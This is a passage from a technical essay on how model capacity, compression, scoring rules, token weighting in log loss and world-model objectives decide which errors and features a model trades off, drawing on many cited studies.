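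Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and found strong superposition. These models must represent more than fifty thousand tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. The average squared overlap between tokens fell roughly in inverse proportion to width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell in inverse proportion to width raised to the power 0.91, close to the predicted power of 1.

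These results suggest that widening a language model usually helps rare and common tokens alike, but they are averages, so they don't show that every token gains. Shi and colleagues point out that the measurements cover only the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into predictions about tokens, so it is still unclear what happens to richer features in the middle layers. They also warn that a neuron that responds to several unrelated things doesn't necessarily mean the network lacks capacity, because random starting values can produce such neurons even when every feature could have its own dimension.

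A layer's capacity in dimensions also differs from its capacity in bits. Shi and colleagues note that rearranging directions doesn't increase the number of distinct states a layer can take at a given precision. Superposition works because sparse features need fewer states. Recording which 10 of 1,000 features are active takes about 78 bits, compared with 1,000 bits if any combination of them could be active.

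Trained networks may also leave some of their capacity unused. The survey describes an experiment by Kong and colleagues (2026), who split neurons into smaller ones with fewer connections while keeping the number of nonzero parameters the same. Accuracy on logic tasks rose, most where many features had been competing for the same neurons. Random splits did nearly as well. If such a simple change can improve a network that much, the original was some way from the limit at which representing one feature better means representing another worse.

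### What compression removes

Engineers often shrink trained models to run them on cheaper hardware, and the results provide a more direct test of what a network loses when its capacity is limited. *Pruning* sets some of a model's weights to zero (meaning its trained parameters, not the priorities in a loss function). *Quantization* stores each weight with fewer bits. *Distillation* trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one.

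In the simplest form of quantization, the computer divides the range of the weights into equal steps and rounds each weight to the nearest one. If the largest weight is 0.7, a 4-bit version has steps of 0.1, and a weight of 0.24 becomes 0.2. A 2-bit version has only the values −0.7, 0 and 0.7, so the same weight becomes 0.

*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), by the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker and colleagues, found that compression preserved image classifiers' overall accuracy but reduced their accuracy on some classes of image. The researchers trained 30 classifiers for each compression method and level, and looked for images that the compressed models usually labelled differently from the originals. *Measure Twice, Cut Once* (2021) describes their method. A follow-up, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), found that overall error hardly changed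 but that a small set of examples accounted for a disproportionate share of it. Using photographs of celebrities, the researchers showed how this could make a model less fair.

An average can hide such losses. If a group makes up 2% of the test images and the model's accuracy on it falls by 20 points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 points. The equal-value rule predicts that cuts will fall on rare groups like this one, because they add little to the average loss.

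Training, as well as size, affects how uneven a model's errors are. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) removed between 80% and 99.5% of the weights in its image models and used long training runs because these both raised accuracy and lowered its measures of bias. Better training can therefore, without adding weights, help the groups that compression would otherwise hurt.

### Compressed language models

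Some of the clearest recent numbers come from *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, in which Marie and Fujita (2025) compressed five language models and tested them on 55 languages. They scored translations with COMET, an automatic quality measure on which higher is better. The table shows how much the scores for translating from English changed when they stored four of the models in a nominal 2-bit format. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

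| Model | French | Bengali | Malayalam | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −8.0 | −19.3 | −12.2 | +3.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.6 | −16.2 | −17.3 | −4.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | −1.2 | −5.3 | −9.3 | −10.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −1.2 | −2.0 | −4.4 | −8.8 |

Compression barely affected the 8-billion-parameter model's French but probably made it unusable for Bengali speakers, so a test in French alone would make the model look almost intact. Larger models lost less than smaller ones on Bengali and Malayalam but more on Zulu, probably because the smallest model could barely translate into Zulu even before compression (it scored 27.3), so its score could not fall much.

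Marie and Fujita warn that COMET scores are comparable only within one language pair, so the table does not show that Bengali translation degraded exactly ten times as much as French. The difference is still too large to attribute to the scale alone.

One of their experiments closely resembles moving the valley's bit from rain to wind. Some quantization methods use a sample of text to work out which weights matter most and store those weights more precisely, so the language of the sample acts as a set of priorities. With a nominal 2 bits per weight, switching the sample from English to Bengali raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score for translating into Bengali from 44.9 to 48.0 and lowered its score for French from 73.8 to 73.5. With 4 bits, the switch changed neither score by more than 0.1.

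The priorities mattered only when capacity was very tight. Even then, the loss for French was tiny and could be due to chance, since each score comes from a single run. These figures also don't cover tasks done wholly in English, which lost its place in the sample.

Increasing a model's precision can leave some users worse off. When the same Llama model translated *into* English, moving from 2 bits to 4 raised the score for French from 79.9 to 81.7 but lowered the score for Bengali from 70.2 to 68.0. Marie and Fujita repeated the comparison with nine settings for how the model picks its words, and the 2-bit version did better on Bengali every time. A second measure, based on matching sequences of characters, showed a much wider gap. Marie and Fujita don't explain the result. It doesn't contradict the guarantee about extra capacity, because that guarantee assumes training finds the best division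 each time, whereas quantization only rounds existing weights.

A better method can also improve every language at once. Marie and Fujita report scores for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model translating from English into six languages. At a nominal 2 bits, the format behind the table beat a rival method, AutoRound, in all six. It scored 79.2 to AutoRound's 63.9 in French, and 59.9 to 34.4 in Bengali. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the two formats don't take up exactly the same space, and AutoRound did better in some other tests. Still, the gaps are large enough that the choice of method matters more than the choice between French and Bengali.

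Other studies have found little or no unevenness. Borgersen and Goodwin (2025), in *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*, compressed a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 131.4 gigabytes to as little as 22.8. They made separate versions using English, Norwegian or Malayalam sample texts to guide the compression, then tested each version on questions in English and Norwegian. The language of the sample made no statistically significant difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons. They conclude that the usual English samples don't disproportionately harm other languages.

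That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. Norwegian is closely related to English, and the model was large and wasn't tested on questions in Malayalam. With about 2,000 questions each, the tests could easily have missed a difference of one percentage point. But the result counts against the idea that compression always sacrifices performance in languages missing from the sample. It also fits Marie and Fujita's finding that the largest models lose the least in most languages.

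Evidence on distillation is thinner. Marie and Fujita cite Diddee and colleagues (2022), who found that distillation's success in translation varied by language and depended heavily on the larger model's confidence and the use of synthetic data. They also cite cases where pruning or quantization improved performance by making a model less likely to fit noise, though the gains were generally on common words and patterns.

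The measure of success also affects which losses show up. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026), a study of quantized multilingual models, weights each available language equally in its task averages, so Swahili counts as much as English. Weighting by number of speakers would make a loss in Swahili much harder to see.

Automatic tests may miss some of the damage. Borgersen and Goodwin summarise a 2024 study by Marchisio and colleagues in which quantization generally lowered multilingual scores by less than 3% on automatic benchmarks. When people judged the outputs, the average drop was 13.1%.

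## How a loss function ranks errors

Weights such as 1 : 4 set how much an error about rain counts relative to an error about wind. When a model forecasts probabilities, its builders also have to decide how bad each wrong probability is. For example, a model might put the chance of rain at 60% when it is really 50%, or the chance of a flood at 0.01% when it is really 1%. Two of the most common loss functions rank these two errors in opposite order.

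### Scores that reward honesty

Some losses reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) gives the example of drawing a ball at random from an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball. Suppose the loss is the sum of the distances between each colour's probability and its outcome, which is 1 if that colour is drawn and 0 if it isn't. A forecaster who gives each colour a probability of one third loses 4/3, whichever ball is drawn. A forecaster who gives each colour a probability of zero loses only 1, even though one of the colours is certain to be drawn.

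A proper scoring rule prevents this, because the forecaster gets the lowest (best) expected score by reporting the true probability. It is *strictly* proper if every other report has a worse expected score. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Brier (1950) was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so a 60% forecast of rain scores 0.16 if it rains and 0.36 if it doesn't. Log loss, which Good proposed in 1952, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the same forecast scores 0.51 if it rains and 0.92 if it doesn't.

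There are infinitely many strictly proper scoring rules. Under all of them, the true probability gets the best expected score, but they can rank two wrong forecasts differently. *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (2025) describes the literature on how to choose among them as very sparse. In *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, Machete (2011) proves that the Brier score penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally, while log loss penalizes overconfidence more. Suppose the true chance of rain is 90%, and one forecaster says 94% while another says 85%. The first forecast is closer to the truth and has the lower expected Brier score, but the second has the lower expected log loss.

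Machete cites the statistician Leonard Savage's remark that any reason for choosing one rule over another must come from how real forecasters fall short of the ideal. A model with enough capacity to get every probability right would do best under every strictly proper rule. The choice of rule matters when the model has to get some probabilities wrong.

### Probabilities and decisions

Schervish (1989) connected scoring rules to decisions in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*. Levinstein illustrates the idea with Alice, who is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Compared with the better choice for the weather, she ends up 2 units worse off if she carries it on a dry day and 3 units worse off if she leaves it at home on a rainy day. Her expected losses from the two choices are equal when the chance of rain is 2/5, because 3/5 × 2 = 2/5 × 3. She should carry the umbrella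 if the chance is any higher.

Every choice between two actions that depends on a yes-or-no event has a threshold like this. Call it *c*, and scale the two losses so that they add up to 1. Acting when the event doesn't happen then costs *c*, and failing to act when it does happen costs 1 − *c*. Someone who trusts a forecast of *p* acts whenever *p* is above *c*. If the event happens, she loses 1 − *c* in each decision whose threshold is above *p*. If it doesn't, she loses *c* in each decision whose threshold is below *p*. Adding up these losses over all thresholds gives a score:

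*S*(*p*, 1) = ∫ (1 − *c*) *w*(*c*) d*c*, from *c* = *p* to 1, if the event happens;

*S*(*p*, 0) = ∫ *c* *w*(*c*) d*c*, from *c* = 0 to *p*, if it doesn't.

The function *w*(*c*) is the weight given to decisions with threshold *c*. Levinstein defines it as the probability density of facing such a decision, multiplied by the expected stakes. Schervish proved that any nonnegative *w* gives a proper scoring rule, and that every proper rule for yes-or-no events has this form, apart from some irregular exceptions. If *w* is positive everywhere, the rule is strictly proper.

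With *w*(*c*) = 2, the integrals are (1 − *p*)² and *p*², which is the Brier score. With *w*(*c*) = 1 / (*c*(1 − *c*)), they are −ln *p* (the integral of 1/*c* from *p* to 1) and −ln(1 − *p*), which is log loss. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) explains that the Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the weights in log loss grow without limit near 0 and 1. Log loss has a weight of about 1,000 at a threshold of 0.1%, compared with 4 at 50%.

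The connection to decisions extends beyond yes-or-no events. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) proves that a loss is a proper scoring rule exactly when it is the loss of some decision-maker who acts on the forecast. Choosing a proper rule therefore means choosing a decision-maker, even if nobody has one in mind. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) makes this point about the continuous ranked probability score, a standard score for forecasts of quantities such as temperature. The score may give too little weight to the part of a forecast that a particular user needs.

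In medicine, researchers often judge a diagnostic test by the area under its ROC curve, which measures how well the test separates patients with a disease from those without it. Calculating this area doesn't require specifying how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm. But *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) recounts a result by Hand that, for a well-calibrated test, the measure amounts to averaging over a particular, undesirable distribution of those relative harms.

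### Two models and two winners

Suppose there are two candidate models of the valley, M1 and M2, of the same size. On some days the true chance of a flood is 1%, but M1 predicts 0.01%. On other days the true chance of rain is 50%, but M2 predicts 60%. The two kinds of day are equally common, and all other predictions by both models are correct. The table shows each model's excess loss on the days it gets wrong, which is its expected loss minus the expected loss from predicting the true probability.

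| | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Forecast | 0.0001 | 0.6 |
| Excess log loss | 0.036 | 0.020 |
| Excess Brier score | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

For M1, the excess log loss is 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.0001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.9999), and the excess Brier score is (0.01 − 0.0001)². M1's excess is nearly twice M2's under log loss but only about a hundredth of M2's under the Brier score, so M2 ranks higher under the first rule and M1 under the second. Both rules are strictly proper, so a builder who cares only about honest probabilities could use either.

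Schervish's theorem also identifies the affected users. A householder on the riverbank can spend 1 on sandbags to avoid flood damage of 200, so her threshold is 0.5%. If she trusts M1, she doesn't buy them on days when the chance of a flood is 1%, and is worse off by an average of 1 on each of those days than if she had bought them. A farmer who postpones mowing when the chance of rain is above 55% does worse with M2. Users whose thresholds lie outside both gaps (0.01% to 1% and 50% to 60%) do equally well with either model.

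These users act on the forecasts without correcting them. As with the faulty rain gauge, someone who knew about the errors could correct for them. But scoring rules can also rank forecasts differently when the forecasts need no correction. In an example from Levinstein, one source always leaves Alice 75% or 25% confident that her team has won, and another tells her the result one time in five but otherwise leaves her at 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated. The first has the better expected Brier score (0.1875 against 0.2), while the second has the better expected log loss (about 0.55 against 0.56).

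Sometimes one forecaster is better than another under every strictly proper scoring rule. Suppose Carol's forecasts are always 80% or 20%, Bob's are always 60% or 40%, and both are calibrated. Flipping a random third of Carol's forecasts would make them as uninformative as Bob's, so his are a garbling of hers, and she is better under every such rule. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) studies when one forecast is better than another under every suitable score. That is a much safer basis for calling a model improved than a better result under one score.

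### How often the choice changes the ranking

Patton (2014), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, shows that all the losses suited to a given kind of forecast rank two forecasters the same way if one has all the information the other has, both use correct models, and neither has errors in its estimated parameters. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the loss. A model too small to represent the weather correctly will usually violate at least one of them.

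Patton's main example is US inflation. Professional forecasters did slightly better than consumers under squared error, but worse under another loss that penalizes errors in one direction more heavily. Both losses reward an honest forecast of the average.

Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, compared ten people who had all forecast the same 21 yes-or-no questions about world events. Their rankings by Brier score and by log loss correlated at only 0.15. One person came third under the Brier score and last under log loss because some of their extreme forecasts were wrong. The sample is small, and Merkle and Steyvers cite earlier studies in which the usual scoring rules ranked forecasters in much the same order. The choice of rule probably matters more for forecasters who make a few very confident mistakes than for most others.

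*Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) describes an exception for forecasts of how a whole divides into shares, such as votes among parties. There are several ways to define the average of such divisions, and for one of them, every suitable loss ranks any two forecasters in the same order. But someone still has to choose which average to forecast, and there is no preferred way to do that from the data.

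### Is accuracy valuable in itself?

Levinstein treats a scoring rule as a summary of the decisions a person expects to face. Someone wondering whether their house will burn down should care about the difference between 1% and 0.01%, because it affects how much they would pay for insurance. Log loss is therefore roughly right for low probabilities of fire, though it also gives weight to the difference between one in a million and one in ten million, which has no practical importance. For rain, most everyday decisions depend on whether the chance is above or below about 50%, so the weight should be highest near there.

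Some developers now choose the weights this way. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) deals with AI agents that forecast whether they will complete a task. One of its rules weights each threshold *c* in proportion to *c*(1 − *c*)³, which peaks at 25%. It is meant to penalize agents that report a good chance of success and then fail, because such errors can delay handing the task to a human.

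Levinstein still considers epistemic value, the value of beliefs as beliefs, "quasi-separable" from practical value. Once a person has settled on her weights, she can judge a forecast without knowing which decision she will use it for. The farmer needn't know whether she will be deciding about mowing or about turning the hay. But her weights still reflect the decisions she expects to face overall. The householder on the riverbank would choose different weights, so an improvement under the farmer's rule may serve some purposes better than others.

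Accuracy-first philosophers hold that accuracy is valuable in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) explains how they use purely epistemic value to argue for rules of rational belief. For example, someone who gives both "rain" and "no rain" a probability of 60% has a total Brier score of 0.52 whether or not it rains. Giving each 50% would improve the score to 0.50 in either case, so we can call the first pair of beliefs irrational without considering any decision.

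Defenders of this view still have to say which rule measures accuracy. According to Levinstein, some think the rule expresses a person's own epistemic values, but a more popular answer is that one rule is objectively correct, usually the Brier score. If so, M1 is the more accurate model, whatever the householder needs, and the choice of loss is neutral in justification. But it is hard to see what fact about truth would make M1's error a hundred times less serious than M2's. The argument that beliefs should obey the laws of probability can't single out the Brier score, because it works equally well with log loss. In *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson make the broader objection, based on scientific progress, that accuracy can't be the only epistemic value.

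### When importance depends on the facts

Even on a purely epistemic view, some truths may be more worth knowing than others. In one Stanford Encyclopedia example, a true belief about fundamental physics is worth ten times as much as one about the number of blades of grass in Hyde Park. Applying fixed weights like these to a strictly proper score leaves it strictly proper, because each weight is a positive constant.

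Levinstein (2018), in *An objection of varying importance to epistemic utility theory*, argues that a fact's importance often depends on what else is true. For example, Dave wants to understand the gravest problem facing humanity. If that problem is AI, facts about machine learning matter most to him, and if it is global warming, facts about the carbon cycle do. When errors are weighted by importance that varies in this way, a person can sometimes expect a better score from misreporting their beliefs than from reporting them honestly.

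Suppose accuracy about whether the river is high matters three times as much when the bridge is closed, because everyone then needs the ferry. A forecaster thinks the river has a 50% chance of being high, and that the bridge closes exactly when it is. If she reports *x*, her expected weighted Brier score is ½ × 3 × (1 − *x*)² + ½ × *x*². She expects 0.5 if she honestly reports 50%, but only 0.375 if she reports 75%. If she thought the closures were unrelated to the river, 50% would be her best report.

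Levinstein proves that no proper rule can include such weights if it also adds up separate scores for each proposition, always gives a better score when beliefs move closer to the truth, and changes smoothly. Levinstein concludes that the accuracy-first approach can't capture everything that matters about having accurate beliefs. Dropping the requirement to add up separate scores might help, but Levinstein knows of no such rule that works.

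Janda (2023), in *A scoring rule and global inaccuracy measure for contingent varying importance*, replies with a weighted rule meant to meet all the conditions. It adjusts each report before scoring it. In the river example, it would treat a report of 50% as 75%, leave 0% and 100% as they are, and adjust the reports in between to fit. The weighted Brier score of the adjusted number is lowest at 75%, so the forecaster does best by reporting 50%. This is consistent with Levinstein's theorem, because the theorem is about putting varying weights on a score that is already proper, and Janda puts them on an improper one.

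But the adjustment depends on the forecaster's probabilities for the river and the bridge together, which Janda accepts is a demanding assumption. Each set of beliefs therefore needs its own rule. That may be enough for judging beliefs that are already known, but it is less useful for training a model, where the loss has to be computed from the forecast and the outcome.

Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by including in the model's input whether the bridge is closed. The weight is then the same whether or not the river is high, and the true probability is again the best forecast.

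### How log loss weighs words

Developers usually train language models with log loss, also called cross-entropy. At each position in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually comes next. *Beyond Uniform Token Training* (2026) points out that the standard version weights all positions equally.

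Log loss gives common tokens most of the weight, regardless of what a token means to a reader. If a timetable reads "no sailings on Sunday" and the model halves the probability of "no", the loss at that position rises by ln 2, or about 0.69, the same as for halving the probability of a harmless word. Log loss also heavily penalizes underestimating rare tokens. Cutting a token's probability from 1% to 0.01% adds 4.6 to the loss each time that token appears.

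Several recent methods change these weights. *Beyond Uniform Token Training* trains recommender systems that represent each item as a sequence of tokens, and gives the earlier tokens more weight. *Towards Generalization of Block Attention via Automatic Segmentation and Block Distillation* (2026) trains models to process text in separate blocks. It measures how much harder each token is for a teacher model to predict when the text is split up, and gives more weight to the tokens whose difficulty increases most. The rest get a base weight of about 0.1.

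*Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) weights tokens in the loss by TF-IDF, a measure that is high for words that are frequent in one document but rare across the collection. It also describes methods, including one by Pan and colleagues (2025), that learn the weights to improve results on a chosen validation task, so the builders' purpose directly shapes the loss. *POTracker* (2026), which trains language models to write standardized reports on power outages, gives each token in the vocabulary its own weight.

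Some of these weights, such as POTracker's, distort the model's probabilities in the same way as the bridge because they depend on which token comes next. If "outage" and "event" each have a 50% chance of coming next and "outage" has three times the weight, the loss is lowest when the model gives "outage" a probability of 75%. A weight based on position is the same whichever token comes next, so the true probabilities still give the lowest loss.

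*Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) divides reweighting methods for fine-tuning into two families. One family bases the weights on the probability the model gave to the correct token. These weights depend on which token is correct, so they can distort probabilities in this way. The other family bases the weights on the model's overall uncertainty before the token appears, which avoids this distortion if training treats the weights as fixed.

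The developers of a report-writing model may want it tilted towards certain words. But that tilt is a fault in a model whose probabilities other people will rely on, and extra capacity won't remove it, because even a perfectly trained model would output 75%.

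## Choosing what to predict: raw observations, learned features or only what a goal needs

A loss function rates errors in a model's predictions, so the builders first have to choose what the model predicts. Suppose the ferry operator puts a camera over the river and wants a model that predicts what comes next from each picture. The builders could train it to predict the next picture, a learned summary of the next picture, or only the quantities that matter for deciding when to sail. Each target leaves out more than the one before it.

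### Raw observations

Predicting every pixel is close to neutral when a model has enough capacity, because any other summary of the picture can be produced from one detailed enough to rebuild the whole picture. A model with less capacity has to leave something out, and the pixel error determines what, even though nobody has marked anything in the picture as important.

*Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) examines this with autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from it. An image made of *D* pixel values is a point in a space with *D* dimensions, and photographs vary much more along some directions in that space than along others. If the network is linear and can keep only *K* numbers, it minimizes squared pixel error by keeping the *K* directions with the most variance.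 Reverse water-filling follows the same logic. In the operator's pictures, passing clouds might change half the pixels, while the windsock on the jetty covers only twenty, so a small model will use its capacity on the clouds.

Balestriero and LeCun tested whether the high-variance directions are the useful ones by filtering the photographs in TinyImageNet, which show 200 kinds of object. They made two slightly overlapping versions. One kept only the top directions, which account for 90% of the variance in the pixels, and the other kept only the bottom directions, which account for 20%. A classifier trained and tested on the first version named the object correctly 45% of the time, compared with 55% for one trained and tested on the second. The detail that a pixel loss weights least was therefore more useful for recognizing objects.

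They also work out when the two aims agree. Suppose one encoder *V* feeds both a classifier *W* and a decoder *Z*, and training minimizes

‖*W*ᵀ*V*ᵀ*X* − *Y*‖² + λ‖*Z*ᵀ*V*ᵀ*X* − *X*‖²,

where *X* holds the images, *Y* holds their labels, and λ sets how much reconstruction counts. The aims are aligned if the best encoder is the same for every λ. This happens exactly when the top *K* eigenvectors of *X*ᵀ*X* and of *Y*ᵀ*Y* span the same space. The first of these tables records how similar each pair of images is, pixel by pixel, and the second records which pairs share a label. So the *K* strongest patterns of similarity among the pixels have to match the *K* strongest patterns among the labels.

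Real datasets did not meet this condition exactly, so Balestriero and LeCun measured how close each one came. The conflict nearly vanished for images without a background, even when the summary had only a fifth as many numbers as the image. This makes sense because nearly everything that varies in such images is part of the object. The conflict grew when the same kind of photograph had to be sorted into 100 classes instead of 10. For TinyImageNet, alignment rose only in proportion to the size of the summary and was complete only when the summary was as large as the image.

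Even where the aims differ, improving a model for one need not make it much worse for the other. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders that were identical except that one in each pair also had to classify its images into ten kinds of object. For a given reconstruction error, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. The extra task therefore made the summaries far more useful for classification without noticeably worsening reconstruction. An equal average error doesn't prove that every detail survived equally well, but nobody lost much by this measure.

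Builders can also influence what a model learns from pixel prediction by hiding parts of the image and training the model to fill them in. In the linear analysis, hiding patches helped with the 100-class photographs but hurt with a set of handwritten Arabic digits, unless the patches were single pixels. Adding Gaussian noise instead provably makes no difference to any classification task. The best patch size varied with the dataset and is hard to tune without knowing what the summaries are for.

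### Learned features

A *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, predicts a summary of the next observation instead of the observation itself. LeCun proposed the design in 2022. An encoder *f* turns each observation into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a predictor *g* uses the current embedding to forecast the next one. Training minimizes

E‖*g*(*f*(*X*ₜ)) − *f*(*X*ₜ₊₁)‖² + λ × *R*(*f*(*X*ₜ)).

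The first term is the prediction error. If it were the only term, the encoder could give every picture the same embedding, which would make the forecast always right but useless. The second term prevents this *collapse*, for example by penalizing embeddings that aren't spread out enough.

A model that predicts learned features can skip details that would be pointless to predict, such as changing light and shifting backgrounds (*Vision-Predictor-Action*, 2026). This can save a lot of computation. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained a model of this type with 15 million parameters that plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained networks and remains competitive on a range of control tasks. One drawback, which the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) points out, is that the model produces no picture that a person could check.

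Someone or something still has to determine what the model may ignore. In the version for still images, the designers do this by hand. They make altered copies of each image, perhaps with different colours or brightness, and train the encoder to give all the copies similar embeddings. Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, describe this as knowing in advance what is uninformative, which they consider more broadly applicable than saying in advance what is informative. They have a point, since a model can recognize and count objects well without their exact colours. But ignoring colour would badly serve a farmer who uses it to judge whether hay is dry.

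Van Assel and colleagues also prove, for linear models, that the alterations have to match the irrelevant variation well enough. More data can't make up for a poor match, although a large enough sample can if the data is labelled. Joint embedding needs a less exact match than reconstruction when the irrelevant variation is large, and a more exact one when it is small. The better target therefore depends on how much of the data is irrelevant, which depends on the user.

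### Unpredictable but important

World models that learn from video usually have no such list of alterations. Their training objective favours whatever can be predicted from one moment to the next, and some important things can't be predicted that way. Suppose a lamp on the far bank shows whether a barge is coming and changes at random from minute to minute. The ferry operator needs to know what the lamp shows now, even though nobody can forecast it.

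Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, tested a case like this. Each image had a small patch in one corner that was randomly light or dark, over a moving background that was fully predictable. An agent earned a reward only if its action matched the patch. After training, Pendharkar used a simple classifier to read the patch's state from the embedding. The classifier was right 51% of the time with a standard JEPA, which is about chance. It was right every time with pixel reconstruction, because that model kept everything, including features irrelevant to the reward.

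Increasing the embedding from 16 numbers to 1,024 didn't solve the problem, raising accuracy only from 51% to 56%. Making the patch more predictable did help, although its importance for the reward hadn't changed. Giving the model reward labels on only 2% of the steps also helped, raising accuracy to 77%. Pendharkar's environments are tiny and artificial, so they show that the problem can occur but not how often.

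An unpredictable feature can survive if it helps to predict something else. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, prove that an ideally trained JEPA keeps the *set* of features whose present values carry the most information about that same set's next values. In symbols, it keeps the set *S* with the largest

*I*(*Y*ₜ(*S*); *Y*ₜ₊₁(*S*)),

where *Y*ₜ(*S*) stands for the values of those features at time *t*, and the choice is among sets that exactly fill the embedding's capacity.

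For example, suppose the camera can see the lamp, a barge and two gates on the farm, and the embedding has room for only two of these. The lamp is green or red at random. The barge moves or waits depending on the lamp's color a minute earlier. Each gate is open half the time and has an 85% chance of staying as it is from one minute to the next.

| Pair kept | Information about its own next state (bits) |
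|---|---|
| Lamp and barge | 1.00 |
| Both gates | 0.78 |
| One gate, with the lamp or the barge | 0.39 |

Neither the lamp nor the barge carries any information about its own future, but together they are the best pair. Now suppose the farmer fits stiffer hinges, so that each gate has a 95% chance of staying as it is. The two gates then carry 1.43 bits of information about their future, and a model trained on the new pictures drops the lamp and the barge. The model is now useless to the ferry operator, even though nothing on the river has changed.

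Levy and colleagues found both effects in trained networks. They used collages of small photographs and embeddings of only three numbers, so features had to compete for room. A random light became easier to read from the embedding as it became more useful for predicting which photograph would change. In another experiment, strengthening the link between two photographs made the model represent that pair better and a second, unrelated pair worse. Adding a loss for reconstructing one photograph often made the model represent its partner better too, and the other pair worse. That last experiment used a single training run for each setting, so its details are less certain.

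These results fit the argument that no improvement is neutral, but they come from models with very little capacity. *MotionJEPA* (Karmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed that limit by training models with 192-number embeddings on simple video games whose state takes at most eight numbers to describe, not counting speeds. One game was a version of Pong, with a fast ball, two bats that the agent controls and a slowly changing score. The table shows a separate network's error in recovering each feature from the embedding, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average.

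| How training prevented collapse | Ball | Bats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading the embeddings out | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| Recovering the agent's action from two embeddings | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| Spreading them out and recovering what changed in the picture | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

The first method kept information about the score but lost information about the rest of the game, and the second kept only what the agent controls. The third, which Karmann and colleagues designed, kept everything. It was 0.001 worse than each rival on that rival's best feature, a difference few users could notice. Lack of capacity can't explain what the first two methods lost, so their builders needed a better training method and didn't have to choose between the ball and the score. Tuning the first method also recovered most of the lost information in Pong, though not in the other two games.

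Spare room in the embedding may not help by itself, because the spreading term has to fill it with something. Levy and colleagues recount an experiment by the Enigma Team in which a small, unchanging pattern added to each video filled most of the embedding. A fixed pattern is perfectly predictable, so its fine details add nothing to the prediction error however much room they take up. Achituve, Dikstein and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models*, used the room better by training a model to put the most predictive information in the first few numbers of its embedding. The model reached its goals more often than a tuned fixed-width model and used less capacity on average when planning.

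Some builders prefer to keep what the agent can control. *CF-JEPA* (2026) splits the embedding into a controllable part and an uncontrollable part. On a simulated robot arm, the controllable part retained the arm and left out the distractions. This rule suits a robot arm but would work poorly in the valley, where the farmer and the ferry operator both depend on weather neither can control. In Pendharkar's experiments, a method based on controllability also failed to keep the patch that decided the reward. Karmann and colleagues conclude that the best ranking of features depends on the task, because short-term plans need fast-changing features and long-term plans need slow ones.

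### Only what a goal needs

If the builders know what the model is for, they can leave out everything it doesn't need for that purpose. Grimm and colleagues give an exact criterion for which models are good enough.

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* π is a rule for choosing actions, and a *value function* gives the total future reward an agent can expect from each state if it follows a policy, with later rewards discounted. Planning programs often start with a rough guess *v* at these values and improve it with the *Bellman operator*:

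*T*π[*v*](*s*) = E[*r*(*s*, *A*) + γ*v*(*S*′)].

The improved value of state *s* is the reward for taking action *A* there plus the discount factor γ times the value that *v* gives to the next state *S*′, averaged over the actions the policy might choose and the states that might follow. A program that doesn't know the true probability of each next state has to use its world model's estimates.

Two models are *value equivalent* with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if their Bellman operators give the same result for every policy and function in those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions gets the same results from either model, so its builders can choose the one that needs less capacity.

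The larger the sets, the fewer models qualify. Suppose there are |*S*| states and |*A*| actions, and the sets contain *m* independent policies and *k* independent functions. Grimm and colleagues prove that the space of qualifying models has at most

|*S*| × (|*S*| × |*A*| − *mk*)

dimensions. When *m* reaches |*A*| and *k* reaches |*S*|, this is zero, and only the true model is left. If the system is too small to represent the true model, nothing qualifies. A demand to serve every purpose is therefore a demand for a perfect model, a conclusion close to later proofs that broadly competent agents must have accurate models.

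### Why the most accurate model can be the wrong one

The usual alternative is *maximum likelihood*, which picks the model that gives the highest probability to what happened, or equivalently the lowest log loss. An example adapted from Grimm and colleagues shows how this method can go wrong when capacity is limited.

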